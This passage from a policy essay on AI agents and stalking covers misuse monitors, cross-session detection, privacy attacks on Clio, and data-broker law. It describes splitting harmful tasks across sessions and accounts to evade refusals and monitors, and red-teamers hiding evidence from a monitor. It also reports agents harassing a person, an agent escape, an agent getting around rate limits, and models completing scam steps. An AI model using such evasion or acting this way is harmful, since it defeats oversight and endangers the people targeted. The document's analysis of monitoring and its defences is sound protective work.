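Automatic summaries can shorten this work. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system Anthropic introduced to monitor agents that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. If a reviewer agrees that the result looks suspicious, they read the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. Anthropic's staff checked summaries of single interactions and found 96% accurate enough to judge whether there was harm. Confirmed misuse can lead to a warning or a ban, which might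 prevent Varga's next search but would come too late to keep this address from him.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that true and false alarms often have similar scores, so reviewers cannot easily save time by starting with the highest ones. Adding a second automatic check would probably help less than its error rates suggest, because a second model reading the same ordinary-looking session would probably make many of the same mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut 100,000 false alarms to 1,000 and keep 81 of the 90 true ones.

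Review also reduces users' privacy. A survivor who asks an agent what her former husband could find out about her may not want a stranger at an AI company to read the answer. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions.

Asking the user about his purpose is much less burdensome than blocking or human review. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes experiments in which a flag added a warning to the assistant's instructions mid-conversation. An agent could respond to a similar warning by asking why the user wants the address and what he plans to do with it. Most honest users could answer in a sentence, so the company could reasonably ask 100,000 of them. It could also ask before the agent orders the report, when a question may still keep a stalker from getting the address.

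Even a false answer could help the company decide which sessions need human review, because later steps in the session may contradict it. If such contradictions appeared in only one in 100 of the harmless sessions that the monitor flagged, reviewers would have about 1,000 false alarms to read instead of 100,000. They would still miss a man who gives a plausible reason, takes the address and ends the session.

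## Monitoring across sessions, accounts and companies

Suppose Varga ends the session once he has Adler's address. A week later he opens a new one and asks which evenings a certain choir rehearses, and a week after that he asks in another session for help with a friendly note to a former colleague. Varga can use everything he learned in the earlier sessions, but a session monitor has no record of them.

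If each of the three sessions scores 2 out of 10, none reaches a threshold of 5, and adding more sessions like them would not change that. A better model would not solve this, because no single session shows that all three are about the same woman.

### What a user gains by starting afresh

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this helps someone who wants to do harm. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit (a fake login page and an email that lures someone to it) and an incendiary device, into smaller tasks. They gave the tasks to nine models in three ways: all in one message, one at a time in a single conversation, and each in a new session. An attempt counted as a success if the results met at least half the items on a checklist.

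The average success rate was 18.7% with one message, 26% in one conversation and 37.4% across sessions. The models also refused less often as the tasks were spread out, which suggests that the overall goal became harder to detect.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 were exceptions, because splitting the work did not meaningfully raise their success rates. GPT-5.6-sol did not produce a login page, a phishing email or any part of the incendiary device in any run. But it completed 48% of the split tasks in Kothamasu and colleagues' benchmark, so the effect of splitting depends on the task as well as the model. Two projects are too few to show which tasks are most vulnerable.

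The phishing project began with a search for a named person's email address, the only step that resembles Varga's. The checklist gave no credit for finding the address, so the success rates do not measure how often the models found it.

### Keeping a record for each user

A company can connect sessions under one account if it keeps part of the user's history. Keeping only the latest requests takes few resources, but a busy user's older requests soon drop out of the record. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, instead kept the requests that a small guard model had rated most suspicious, up to 30 from a history of 10 to 400 requests. A second model read those requests together and classified the user as harmful or not.

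The test used harmful questions about biology and computer security that a model had broken into innocent-looking pieces. With a large model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when scoring single requests to 0.86 when scoring users. With a smaller judge, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. When a harmful user's history also contained many harmless requests, the false-positive rate rose significantly with every judge. Long histories are also a problem for honest users, because the 30 most suspicious of 400 innocent requests will look worse than the 30 most suspicious of 40.

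Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a record of what the agent has produced for the user. Experts first list the components of each harmful project. For each session, a language model reads the agent's output, but not the user's requests, and marks the components that appear in it. Magnet adds these to the components found in the user's earlier sessions, and flags the user once the combined record contains a set share of any one project's components.

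If v_j is the list of marks for session j, with 1 for each component that appeared and 0 for each that did not, the merged record is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ v_n,

where ∨ means that a component counts as present if it appeared in any session. Harmless sessions and repeated requests therefore add nothing to the record, and nothing ever leaves it. Magnet ignores the requests because a user can give any reason for wanting something, whereas it is harder to disguise a working login page.

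Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on a balanced set of 336 scenarios. The percentages they published imply the following counts:

| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 168 | Harmless scenarios flagged, out of 168 | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each session separately | 75 | 3 | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Judges the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 121 | 7 | 72.0% | 81.8% |
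| Magnet | 126 | 6 | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. Magnet caught only five more attacks than the detector that kept 20 messages, a difference that could be due to chance. Magnet held up better in another test, where the researchers added 25 copies of one session to each history. Its recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%.

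Six false alarms in 168 is a rate of 3.6%. Some may have been justified, because the harmless scenarios included failed attacks as well as ordinary conversations. But a rate anywhere near that is too high for a company with millions of honest users to ban people automatically.

### Five components of a profile

An invented version of Magnet for stalking might list five components: a person's identity, home address, routine, close contacts and means of contact. The company flags a user who holds three of them. In his first session Varga gets Adler's address, in his second he learns when she goes to choir practice, and in his third he gets the names of her closest friends. His merged record is

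(0, 1, 0, 0, 0) ∨ (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) ∨ (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 1, 0),

so the third session triggers a flag, although each session contributed only one component.

A process server would also trigger the flag. She has to establish which of several people with the same name is the defendant, where he lives and when he is likely to be at home, which gives her (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), and she may do this for every difficult defendant. Varga could escape the flag by using three accounts, because each would hold only one component. If the company lowered the threshold to one, it would flag everybody who had ever looked up an address.

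The components would also have to concern the same person. Someone who asks for an aunt's address, a plumber's working hours and the names of a singer's friends has collected three components but no profile of anyone. The company would therefore need to keep, for each user, a separate record of each person the user asks about. Its software would have to recognise that "Ruth Adler", "Ruth from the choir" and a username all refer to the same woman, which is the same matching problem that profiling agents face.

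Another problem is that Magnet's record never shrinks. Over ten years, an honest user might accumulate marks by asking an agent for a friend's new address, her husband's phone number and the days she works. The company could delete marks after a few months, but stalking can last much longer, as it did in Florence's case.

Magnet probably suits phishing better than stalking, because a working phishing kit has few innocent uses, while most people who want an address have a legitimate reason. Isak and Dressman suggest tracking intent as a separate signal and combining it with the record of components. Detecting stalking would depend mostly on the intent signal. Finding three out of five components would justify asking Varga what he is doing, but would be weak grounds for closing his account.

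### Connecting different accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) present a monitor designed to detect attackers who use several accounts. Some of these researchers had worked on the 2025 buffer, which was designed for cases where the company could trace every request to one user.

An ordinary monitor first gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, taking the session so far into account. The software then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It compares this embedding with the centres of groups it has already formed from other sessions, on any account. It then adds the request to the nearest groups, or starts a new one if none is close enough.

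The software keeps the most suspicious entries in each group. If the new request looks suspicious on its own, or if the group contains several moderately suspicious entries from different sessions, the software calls a second judge. This judge is a language model that reads the new request alongside the group's most suspicious earlier entries, then allows or refuses it. It decides while the user is waiting, so a refusal can stop the next step.

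The cost of checking a request is roughly

first score + comparison with M groups + q × second judge,

where q is 1 if the second judge is needed and 0 otherwise. M is much smaller than the number of past sessions. If 100,000 sessions fell into 1,000 groups, for example, the software would make 1,000 quick comparisons instead of 100,000. In the team's simulated traffic, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than they did with the ordinary monitor.

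The researchers tested the new monitor on hacking exercises that a coordinating agent had divided among many accounts. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75%, with a false-positive rate of 2.7%. The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. On a measure of the slowest detections, attackers completed about 25 harmful steps before being flagged, compared with 37 under the ordinary monitor.

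Brown and colleagues report that this advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor could still catch 85% of attacks, but its false-positive rate rose to 4.3%. At a stricter setting, with a false-positive rate of 1.5%, it caught 66%, compared with 55% for the ordinary monitor. The earlier illustration of ten million sessions had 100,000 harmless sessions for every abusive one, a thousand times the ratio in the team's hardest test.

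Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found ways to keep related sessions from being grouped together, and found that ambiguous entries could remain in a group and cause false alarms. The team changed the design to reduce both problems but says that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. The team also found, unexpectedly, that the monitor could recognise people's attempts to trick a model even when they changed accounts, because they tend to reuse variations of the same text.

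Varga's three accounts would be harder to connect. At least some of his requests would have to look slightly suspicious to the first monitor, and the split pieces in Kothamasu and colleagues' tests seldom did. The grouping step might then put the requests that remained in different groups. The pieces of a hacking attack share traces of their common objective, but a request for Adler's address resembles thousands of other address requests more than it resembles a question about choir rehearsals.

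The company could instead group requests by the person sought. That would link Varga's accounts, but it would also link those of relatives looking for a missing woman or employers checking the same job applicant. This method would probably be most useful when many people target one person. If members of a harassment forum all ask about the same private individual in one week, the sudden interest is unusual unless she has just been in the news.

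Neither Magnet nor the online monitor has yet been tested on tracking or harassing a person. Their results show that evidence from several sessions can expose an attack that can't be seen in any single session, at least when few honest users want the finished product.

### The privacy cost of remembering

A company cannot know in advance which users will turn out to be dangerous, so it would have to keep some information on all of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations.

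In Clio, a model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. A model describes each remaining group, again without private details, and a final check removes any description that still contains them. Analysts might learn that many people want help with job applications, but not who they are. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. When Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 conversations, it found no private information in the final groups.

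These protections would hide Varga as well. A group containing only his account would be too small to keep, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and allows a few authorised staff to trace results to accounts. Anthropic used this version to find accounts that worked together to produce search-engine spam, and others that resold access to Claude. Varga's search for one woman would not leave the large patterns that those abuses did.

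Using Clio, Anthropic also found that its safety classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted advice on their CVs. Tamkin and colleagues think this is probably because CVs are full of personal information, which also appears in the tracking that Anthropic prohibits. A monitor built to find stalkers could easily make the same mistake by flagging a conversation because it contains an address, regardless of what the user is doing with it. At the time of the paper, Anthropic did not automatically ban anyone based on Clio's groups alone.

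Even summaries designed to protect privacy can reveal private details. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked their own copy of Clio, filled with real public chats and invented medical ones. They planted conversations written to make Clio reveal details from a chosen user's chat. Knowing only that user's age, gender and one symptom, they could recover the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The attack worked on fewer users when Clio analysed more conversations.

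Anthropic opened Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to some outside researchers in August 2026. It reported that independent testers had been unable to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider outsiders who plant conversations, and that Clio's privacy now depends mainly on how impractical it is to plant enough of them. That may well be a strong barrier, since an attacker might need millions. The attacker also needs to know personal details about the target, but a former partner would already know a woman's age and much of her medical history.

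A record of who has been looking for whom would be far more sensitive than Clio's summaries. If it leaked, Varga could learn that Adler had been checking what he might find out about her, or an official could learn which journalist was investigating him. Survivors and journalists might stop using agents for such searches if they knew the record existed.

A company could reduce the risk by keeping a record only when an agent returns private details about a named individual. People who use agents to write software or plan holidays would then leave no record. Each record might contain only Magnet's marks and a coded tag for the person sought, and be deleted after a fixed period. If the tag used an ordinary code, anyone with a list of names could encode them and look for matches. A secret key would prevent that, but whoever held the key could still read the record.

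Even this small record would harm some honest users. But a record covering home addresses, which attackers have used to find people at home, is easier to justify than a permanent suspicion score for everyone who talks to a chatbot.

### Activity at other companies

No AI company sees what its users do on other companies' services. Varga could ask one company's agent for the address and another's about the choir, and each company would have a record of only one ordinary request. Isak and Dressman gave all the tasks in an attack to models from a single family. They expect that an attacker would succeed more often by sending each task to the model least likely to refuse it.

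AI companies already exchange some warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses in advanced AI. The group focuses on large-scale dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a case of one person tracking or harassing another would be unlikely to qualify.

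Lantern, a programme that technology companies launched in 2023 to combat child sexual abuse online, is a closer model. When accounts break a member's rules, it shares details such as usernames and email addresses, which other members use as leads for their own investigations. A similar programme for stalking might have helped against Florence, who spread his accounts over many platforms. Once one company had confirmed what he was doing, the others could have used the details it shared to search for his accounts on their own platforms.

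Sharing confirmed violations would help less with a first offence. None of the companies Varga used would have a confirmed violation to report, so they could connect his requests only by sharing information about customers who had broken no rule. They would need a joint register of the people whom users had searched for, which would carry all the dangers of one company's record and be open to more staff. Sharing only confirmed cases is much easier to defend, provided that each company investigates for itself. Otherwise, one mistaken ban could cut off a process server from every agent at once.

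### Models that nobody watches

None of these monitors covers someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer.

Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026), in *Cheap Date?*, tested how well such models can run a romance scam, in which a swindler pretends to love someone to get money. Like Varga's chain, the scam involves finding a person and contacting them through ordinary services. They built imitation dating, social networking and email sites, and gave each of 19 models ten attempts. All 21 runs in which the agent asked for a bank transfer used open models, according to EconoTimes' *Open-Weight Models Reached Bank-Transfer Request Stage in 21 of 190 Tests* (2026).

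The successful runs cost about $0.20 on average. Francis and colleagues estimate that moderately sized open models could reduce the cost of a scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. Very small models were not capable enough. The safeguards of the leading closed models worked, but the researchers did not try to trick those models. The simulated victims were programmed to cooperate, so the study shows that the agents could complete the steps of a scam, but not that real people would fall for the scam.

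Tests by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, support the same conclusion. Only 5% to 7% of the answers it collected about fraud looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and nearly all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards.

Closed models do not always refuse, however. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), ten models played a seller who takes payment in advance as part of a marketplace scam. Grok refused every time, but GPT took the money in 90 of 120 conversations and Claude Sonnet in 78. Sonnet had recognised the scam in 65 of those 78. Monitors may also miss harmful conversations that the model does not refuse. Popular safety filters detected none of the romance-scam dialogues in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025).

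The company behind a closed model can at least examine such sessions later, improve its filters and ban the user. The developer of an open model can't do this when someone runs a copy on their own computer. Some people rent computing power for open models because the larger ones need expensive hardware, and the hosting company could in principle monitor their use. But customers could avoid this by switching hosts or running a smaller model on their own computer.

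Better monitoring by the leading companies may therefore push some determined users towards open models. It would still stop people who don't know how to set one up or don't want to make the effort. Even an agent on Varga's own computer has to order the report containing Adler's new address from a people-search site, which can see the order and decide whether to fill it.

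## Laws and checks on the services that sell the pieces

The people-search site can refuse Varga's order, but few laws require it to ask why he wants the report. Stalking law comes closest to covering everything he did, but it does not apply to the sellers.

### A course of conduct

The main federal stalking offence in the United States, section 2261A of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (govinfo), already treats a chain of acts as a whole. For online stalking, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to kill, injure, harass or intimidate someone, or to put them under surveillance for one of those purposes. They must also prove that the defendant used the post, an internet service or something similar to carry out a course of conduct. That conduct must either have put the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury to herself, a close relative, a partner or a pet, or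 have caused substantial emotional distress, been an attempt to cause it, or been reasonably likely to cause it.

Federal law, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines a course of conduct as two or more acts that show "a continuity of purpose". The acts need not be crimes in themselves. In *United States v. Ackell*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, the charged course of conduct was about 16 months of text messages, images and other electronic communications.

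If Varga and Adler lived in the United States, the advertisement and the message could count as two acts, and the order for Adler's address would help to show that they had one purpose. Adler would not have to prove that she understood the advertisement, because it is enough that the conduct as a whole was likely to distress her. A court also wouldn't have to decide how many lawful steps are too many, a problem that troubles critics of the mosaic theory, because under the statute two are enough if the intent is there.

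A case against Varga would be weakest on intent. He asked the agent to get Adler's attention, and the message was friendly. He would probably say he hoped to renew a friendship. A prosecutor could point to her two years of silence, the mention of her new street, and whatever he had typed to the agent. English law is stricter because it also covers a person who ought to know that his course of conduct amounts to harassment, so a court could convict Varga even if it believed he meant well.

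### When the agent performs the acts

Varga did not choose the advertisement or write the message himself, but that would probably not help him if he had set out to frighten Adler. Under US federal law, someone who wilfully causes an act is as guilty as if he had done it himself, provided the act would have been a crime for him. The intermediary does not have to be guilty of anything, so it doesn't matter that software cannot be. No court appears to have applied this rule to an AI agent in a stalking case yet.

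The statute is of little use when no human intended harm. Adler's cousin, whose agent invited Varga to the surprise party, committed no offence. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh says he did not order the attack, and if that is true, he lacked the necessary intent at the time. He kept the agent running for six days afterwards. If it had kept harassing Shambaugh, a prosecutor could have argued that the operator now wanted it to, but knowing about harassment is not the same as intending it. Civil courts usually handle this kind of carelessness, and the victim would have to show that the harm was foreseeable.

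Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the user, the business that offers the agent or the company that built the model could also be responsible. KC and colleagues explain that this depends on who actually decides the purposes and essential means of using the data, whatever their formal title. They think the EU's AI Act would help less in a case like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market. The GDPR has a gap too, because it exempts purely personal or household activities. European courts interpret this exemption narrowly, but a man who looks up one woman might try to rely on it.

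### The duty of care in *Remsburg v. Docusearch*

After Amy Boyer's murder, her mother, Helen Remsburg, sued Docusearch, the broker that had sold Boyer's details to the killer. The facts in the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc* (2003) show that the company had several chances to question him. On 29 July 1999 he ordered Boyer's date of birth and gave his name, address and telephone number. One of the owners phoned him that day, possibly to verify the order. Docusearch then sent him the birth dates of several other women named Amy Boyer, so he gave the company Boyer's home address to help it find the right woman.

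Over the next six weeks he ordered her Social Security number, her place of work (twice) and her home address. He had already given Docusearch that address, so a careful employee might have wondered why he was paying for it. On 8 September Docusearch told him where she worked, and 37 days later he killed her. The subcontractor who had lied to her on the telephone did not know who wanted the information or why.

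People normally have no duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes, because they can assume the stranger will obey the law. The court recognised an exception where someone's own conduct creates a special temptation and opportunity for crime. It held that selling personal information can create both, since stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results. A broker must therefore take reasonable care towards the person whose information it sells, especially if it does not know the customer or the customer's purpose.

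The court held that the sale of the work address, the fact that mattered most, could not support a claim for intrusion, because anyone can watch a person arrive at work. It held that the sale of a Social Security number might support such a claim, because people reasonably expect the number to stay private. The family could still bring a consumer-protection claim over the lie on the telephone. For a case like Adler's, the duty of care is the most useful part of the ruling, because it depends on what a sale might lead to and not on whether the fact was secret.

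The judges were answering legal questions for a federal court, and the family later settled, so no jury decided whether Docusearch had been careless. The ruling is binding only in New Hampshire. Sherman reports two objections from later debate. One is that a broker might foresee stalking but not murder, and the other is that the Social Security number was irrelevant because the killer already had Boyer's home address. The second objection is fair about the number but not about the workplace address, because he shot her at work. It is also unclear what reasonable care would require of a website that sells reports automatically, without anyone speaking to the customer.

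### Permissible purpose

The lawsuit also included a claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to the order from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. This 1970 law already requires the kind of check that might have stopped Varga. A company that supplies consumer reports, such as a credit bureau, may release one only for a permissible purpose. These purposes include decisions about credit, insurance, employment and housing, as well as court orders and the person's own written instructions, but not curiosity about a former colleague. The company must make its customers identify themselves and certify why they want the report.

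People-search sites say the Act does not apply to them because they are not consumer reporting agencies. A consumer report is information that someone uses, or that the seller expects someone to use, for decisions such as whether to lend to a person or hire them, and the sites tell customers not to use their reports this way. As a result, a man who wants to turn up at a woman's home can use a company that does not check his purpose, even though a landlord screening a tenant has to use one that does.

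A disclaimer does not always exempt a people-search company from the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In 2012 one company paid $800,000 to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had marketed profiles to employers without following the Act. But the case concerned sales for hiring, so it did little for people whose addresses a site sells to private individuals.

In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, proposed a rule to bring more brokers under the Act. Among other things, it would have covered "credit headers", the names, addresses and Social Security numbers at the top of credit reports. Docusearch had obtained Boyer's number from one. The bureau said it wanted to stop sales to scammers, stalkers and spies. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025, under new leadership. The rule would have done less about addresses that sites copy from voter rolls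 and property records.

### One deletion request for every registered broker

California tries to reduce the supply instead. Its Delete Act requires data brokers to register every year, and since January 2026 residents have been able to send all of them one deletion request through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). The platform turns a person's email address, telephone number and other details into scrambled codes, according to the state privacy agency's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (CalPrivacy, 2026). Brokers scramble their own records the same way and look for matches, so they do not receive the details of people they have no record of. If the details match several people, the broker must stop selling the records but does not have to delete them.

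Brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August 2026, and must do so at least once every 45 days. They must also delete the information again if they collect it later, which matters to someone who has just moved. CalPrivacy's *DROP for data brokers* gives the penalty for failing to delete as $200 a day for each request. A broker that ignored 1,000 valid requests for 30 days could therefore face a fine of

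200 × 1,000 × 30 = $6 million.

The same daily fine applies to each day that false information stays in the registry, according to CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026). Registered brokers must disclose, for example, whether they collect precise locations and whether they have shared data with developers of generative AI. In January 2026 the agency fined one company $42,000 for failing to register. The company had resold contact details for millions of people with Alzheimer's disease, drug addiction and other conditions, according to Mondaq's *Is your business a data broker*.

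CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) counts more than 550,000 sign-ups to the platform by the beginning of October. Of these users, 99% had had information deleted by at least one broker, and 70% by 100 or more. Smalley's *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (2026) reports over 600,000 users by 24 November, with an average of more than 200 deletions each, which works out to at least 120 million deletions.

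The platform's greatest weakness, and the one that would matter most to Adler, is that brokers do not have to delete publicly available information. CalPrivacy gives public records as a common example. A people-search site that took her address from a voter roll could therefore mark her record as exempt and keep selling it. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here*, the site would have to tell the agency which provision it was relying on. The agency could then at least challenge a false claim. Sherman found similar exemptions for public records in the consumer privacy laws of 12 states in 2023.

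A second Californian law will require ordinary businesses that receive a deletion request to delete even the information they bought from others, which they can currently keep. The change takes effect in January 2027, and businesses may still keep the information if another exemption applies, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

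### Evidence that deletion works

The platform's figures come from the brokers. Tobin (2026), who writes for a company that makes a privacy app, points out in *The Fine Print* that a broker enters the code "Record deleted" itself. The code can be accurate even if the broker keeps exempt data, information the person gave it directly, and backup copies it has not restored. One deletion might remove a complete profile or a single email address. Independent audits will begin in 2028, and the agency is still writing the rules for them. Tobin wants auditors to compare a sample of the codes with what the brokers hold.

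Outside tests are only beginning. In June, journalists at The Markup asked readers to help find out whether brokers comply (*Californians can protect their personal data with one click*, 2026). *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026) described the platform's effectiveness as still unknown in mid-November.

Their own study tested the older method of writing to each broker. Between October and December 2025, they sent deletion and opt-out requests to every broker registered in California in the names of two invented people. Response rates ranged from 30% to 86%. Some brokers demanded proof of identity before they would stop selling data, which California law forbids. Because the people were invented, the brokers should have had no data on them to delete, so the study measures how brokers handle requests but not whether they delete data.

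Brokers' own reports look better. *Privacy Without Remedy* (2026) found that many brokers had not met California's reporting requirements, but that those that did report said they had fulfilled a high share of requests. The brokers that don't report may well also ignore requests. Publicity seems to help. The Markup's *It's easier for Californians to escape data brokers following a Markup investigation* (2026) reports that journalists found 35 brokers hiding their deletion pages from search engines in 2025. Only eight were still doing so in May 2026.

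The most direct evidence concerns companies that charge people to have their records removed. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) tested four such services with 71 participants, who each used one for a month. On average, the services removed 48.2% of the records they found. Participants checked the records and found that only 41.1% were about them. The rest were about other people with similar details. If the services removed correct and mistaken matches at the same rate, only about one in five of the records they found was both about the customer and removed. More than three-quarters of the participants were students, who may have fewer records than older people. The paper also cites an earlier test in which services removed 35% of records and people working by hand removed 70%.

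Even a high removal rate may not hide an address. Suppose that 20 sites sell Adler's address and each deletes it with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 delete it is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

At 99% per site, the chance rises to about 82%. Varga's agent needs only one site that still has the address, and searching the others takes little extra effort. Deletion would still make his search slower and less certain, and leave fewer sources to confirm a match. A better measure of success would be whether a hired searcher can still find a volunteer's current address after the volunteer has used the platform.

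### Daniel's Law

New Jersey gives a small group stronger protection. The state passed Daniel's Law after a gunman killed Judge Esther Salas's son, Daniel, in 2020. Judges, prosecutors, police officers and certain others can tell a company to stop disclosing their home address or unlisted telephone number. The company must comply within ten business days and can owe at least $1,000 per violation if it doesn't. The law covers addresses from public records, which California's exemption lets companies keep selling.

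Since 2023, people protected by the New Jersey law have been able to transfer their claims to someone else. Atlas Data Privacy, a company that collected claims from about 19,000 of them, sued well over 100 businesses in early 2024. Many of the businesses argued that the law violates their First Amendment right to free speech because it punishes them for publishing true, lawfully obtained facts. A federal judge rejected that argument in November 2024. In 2025, the federal appeals court asked New Jersey's Supreme Court what degree of fault makes a company liable for damages. The answer matters because a law that punishes innocent mistakes is harder to reconcile with free speech. Also in 2025, a federal judge struck down a similar law in West Virginia.

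Businesses complain that Atlas sent its requests in huge batches so that it could sue, while Atlas says companies comply because the penalties are large. Both could be right. The penalties give a broker a strong incentive to remove a protected address, but no published study has measured whether the law has prevented attacks. The law also would not protect Adler, who holds no public office.

### Location data and purpose limitation

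The FTC has dealt with location data one company at a time. In January 2024 it announced its first ban on selling sensitive location data, in a settlement with the broker X-Mode and its successor. Similar orders followed for other firms, including Mobilewalla, which had kept data from advertising auctions, even those it did not win. The sensitive places covered by these orders include clinics, places of worship and shelters for domestic abuse survivors. Such an order could hide a survivor's visit to a shelter if the broker applies it properly, but a competitor can keep selling the same kind of data until the FTC acts against it too. Maryland and Oregon have since passed laws that ban the sale of precise location data more generally. None of these rules would have stopped Varga, who never used phone location data.

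In Europe, by contrast, the GDPR's rule of purpose limitation restricts what an organisation can do even with personal data it already holds. To judge whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, the organisation must consider how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the consequences for the person, and any safeguards. The rule also covers public information. A site that copied Adler's address from an electoral register to sell to anyone for a few euros would struggle to pass this test.

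European data protection law is less useful when different companies hold the pieces. KC and colleagues note that European courts have examined how a single company combines data from its own services. But in the Adler case, each of the five companies could state a compatible purpose for its own step. National exceptions also limit the law. Sweden has long allowed people-search sites to claim constitutional protection as publishers, and these sites have sold addresses and birth dates much as American sites do.

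### Checking the buyer

The sellers could also add checks without waiting for a new law. A people-search site could ask for proof of identity and a reason before releasing a current address, which would interrupt Varga's chain at the first call. According to Sherman, someone who wants a criminal record from the police in Washington, D.C., typically has to fill in a form with personal details and may have to show official identification. The same person can often buy a profile online with only a bank card.

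Identity checks have a mixed record. Credit reporting companies have had to check their customers for decades, but in 2005 the broker ChoicePoint revealed that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought data on about 145,000 people. Docusearch had its customer's real name and address, and didn't report any concern about either. Identity checks mainly deter people who fear getting caught, and make buyers easier to find afterwards. Checks on why a buyer wants the data are stronger if the buyer has to provide evidence. A process server can give a case number, but a man looking for his lost sister may have no evidence to provide.

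The check would burden people like him, buyers without official documents, and survivors who don't want a data broker to keep a copy of their passport. As a compromise, brokers could sell a town or an old address without checks and require evidence only for the current street address. No published experiment has measured how many stalkers such a check would stop, or how many honest buyers would give up.

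### Limits on searches and audiences

A site could limit how many people each customer can look up in a day. This would hinder a forum that builds dossiers on dozens of targets, or anyone who copies a whole database, but it would also inconvenience heir tracers and journalists with long lists of names. It would not have stopped Varga, who needed only one report. Agents may also get around limits without being told to. In an experiment described earlier, an agent that received an error for making too many requests looked for the same file elsewhere.

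A minimum audience size for advertisements applies to the fourth call in Varga's chain, and researchers have tested it more directly than any of the other checks. The LinkedIn and Facebook experiments suggest that an enforced minimum stops an advertiser from targeting one person alone, but that the advertiser can still show her and a group of strangers an ad containing a line that only she would understand. The limit barely affects most advertisers, although a small village shop might struggle to find 300 suitable customers.

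### Warning the person searched for

Adler did not know that anyone had bought her address until the message arrived. If the site had told her about the sale, she could have warned her neighbours or gone to the police. The alert would not prevent any of the steps, but it would give her time before the next one. It would work better if the site waited before releasing the report so that she could object.

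The GDPR already requires something similar in many cases. A company that obtains a person's data from elsewhere must normally tell the person within a month, although it does not have to tell them about each sale. Credit bureaus also show people who has requested their reports. Alerting people when someone searches for them on a people-search site appears to be untested. The website Florence used instead alerted him when the women's details changed.

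An alert could also do harm. If Adler looked up Varga to find out whether he had moved to her city, a notice naming her would reveal that she was still afraid of him. A defendant who learned that a process server was looking for him might move again, and an official could find out about a reporter's investigation. The site could leave out the searcher's name, but then many people would be frightened by a notice prompted only by a former classmate's search. To send notices, the site would also need a reliable way to contact everyone in its database, and that contact information would be valuable enough to sell.

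### Identifying the agent

A people-search site usually receives an order from a browser and cannot tell whether a person or an agent placed it. New technical standards let an agent attach a digital signature that a website can verify. The signature can show which company operates the agent, and some schemes can also identify the customer the agent is acting for. Visa introduced such a system for shopping agents in October 2025.

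A site that recognised Varga's agent could require him to confirm the order himself, or refuse to sell current addresses to agents at all. The AI company could also tell the site that the company's monitor was still checking the session. If the advertising platform and the messaging service kept the same identifier, investigators could later connect the calls much more easily, which would help Adler prove a course of conduct.

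The signature does not show what the user intends, and it works only if the agent provides it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of disguising a shopping agent as an ordinary browser. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can omit the signature, so a site that wanted to stop such agents would have to challenge every visitor without one. That would burden people who browse anonymously, including survivors, and disabled people who rely on software to use websites for them. An identifier that stays the same across services would also let companies follow honest users between them. The shopping systems show that agents can identify themselves, but nobody has tested whether this reduces stalking.

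### Open records and personal safety

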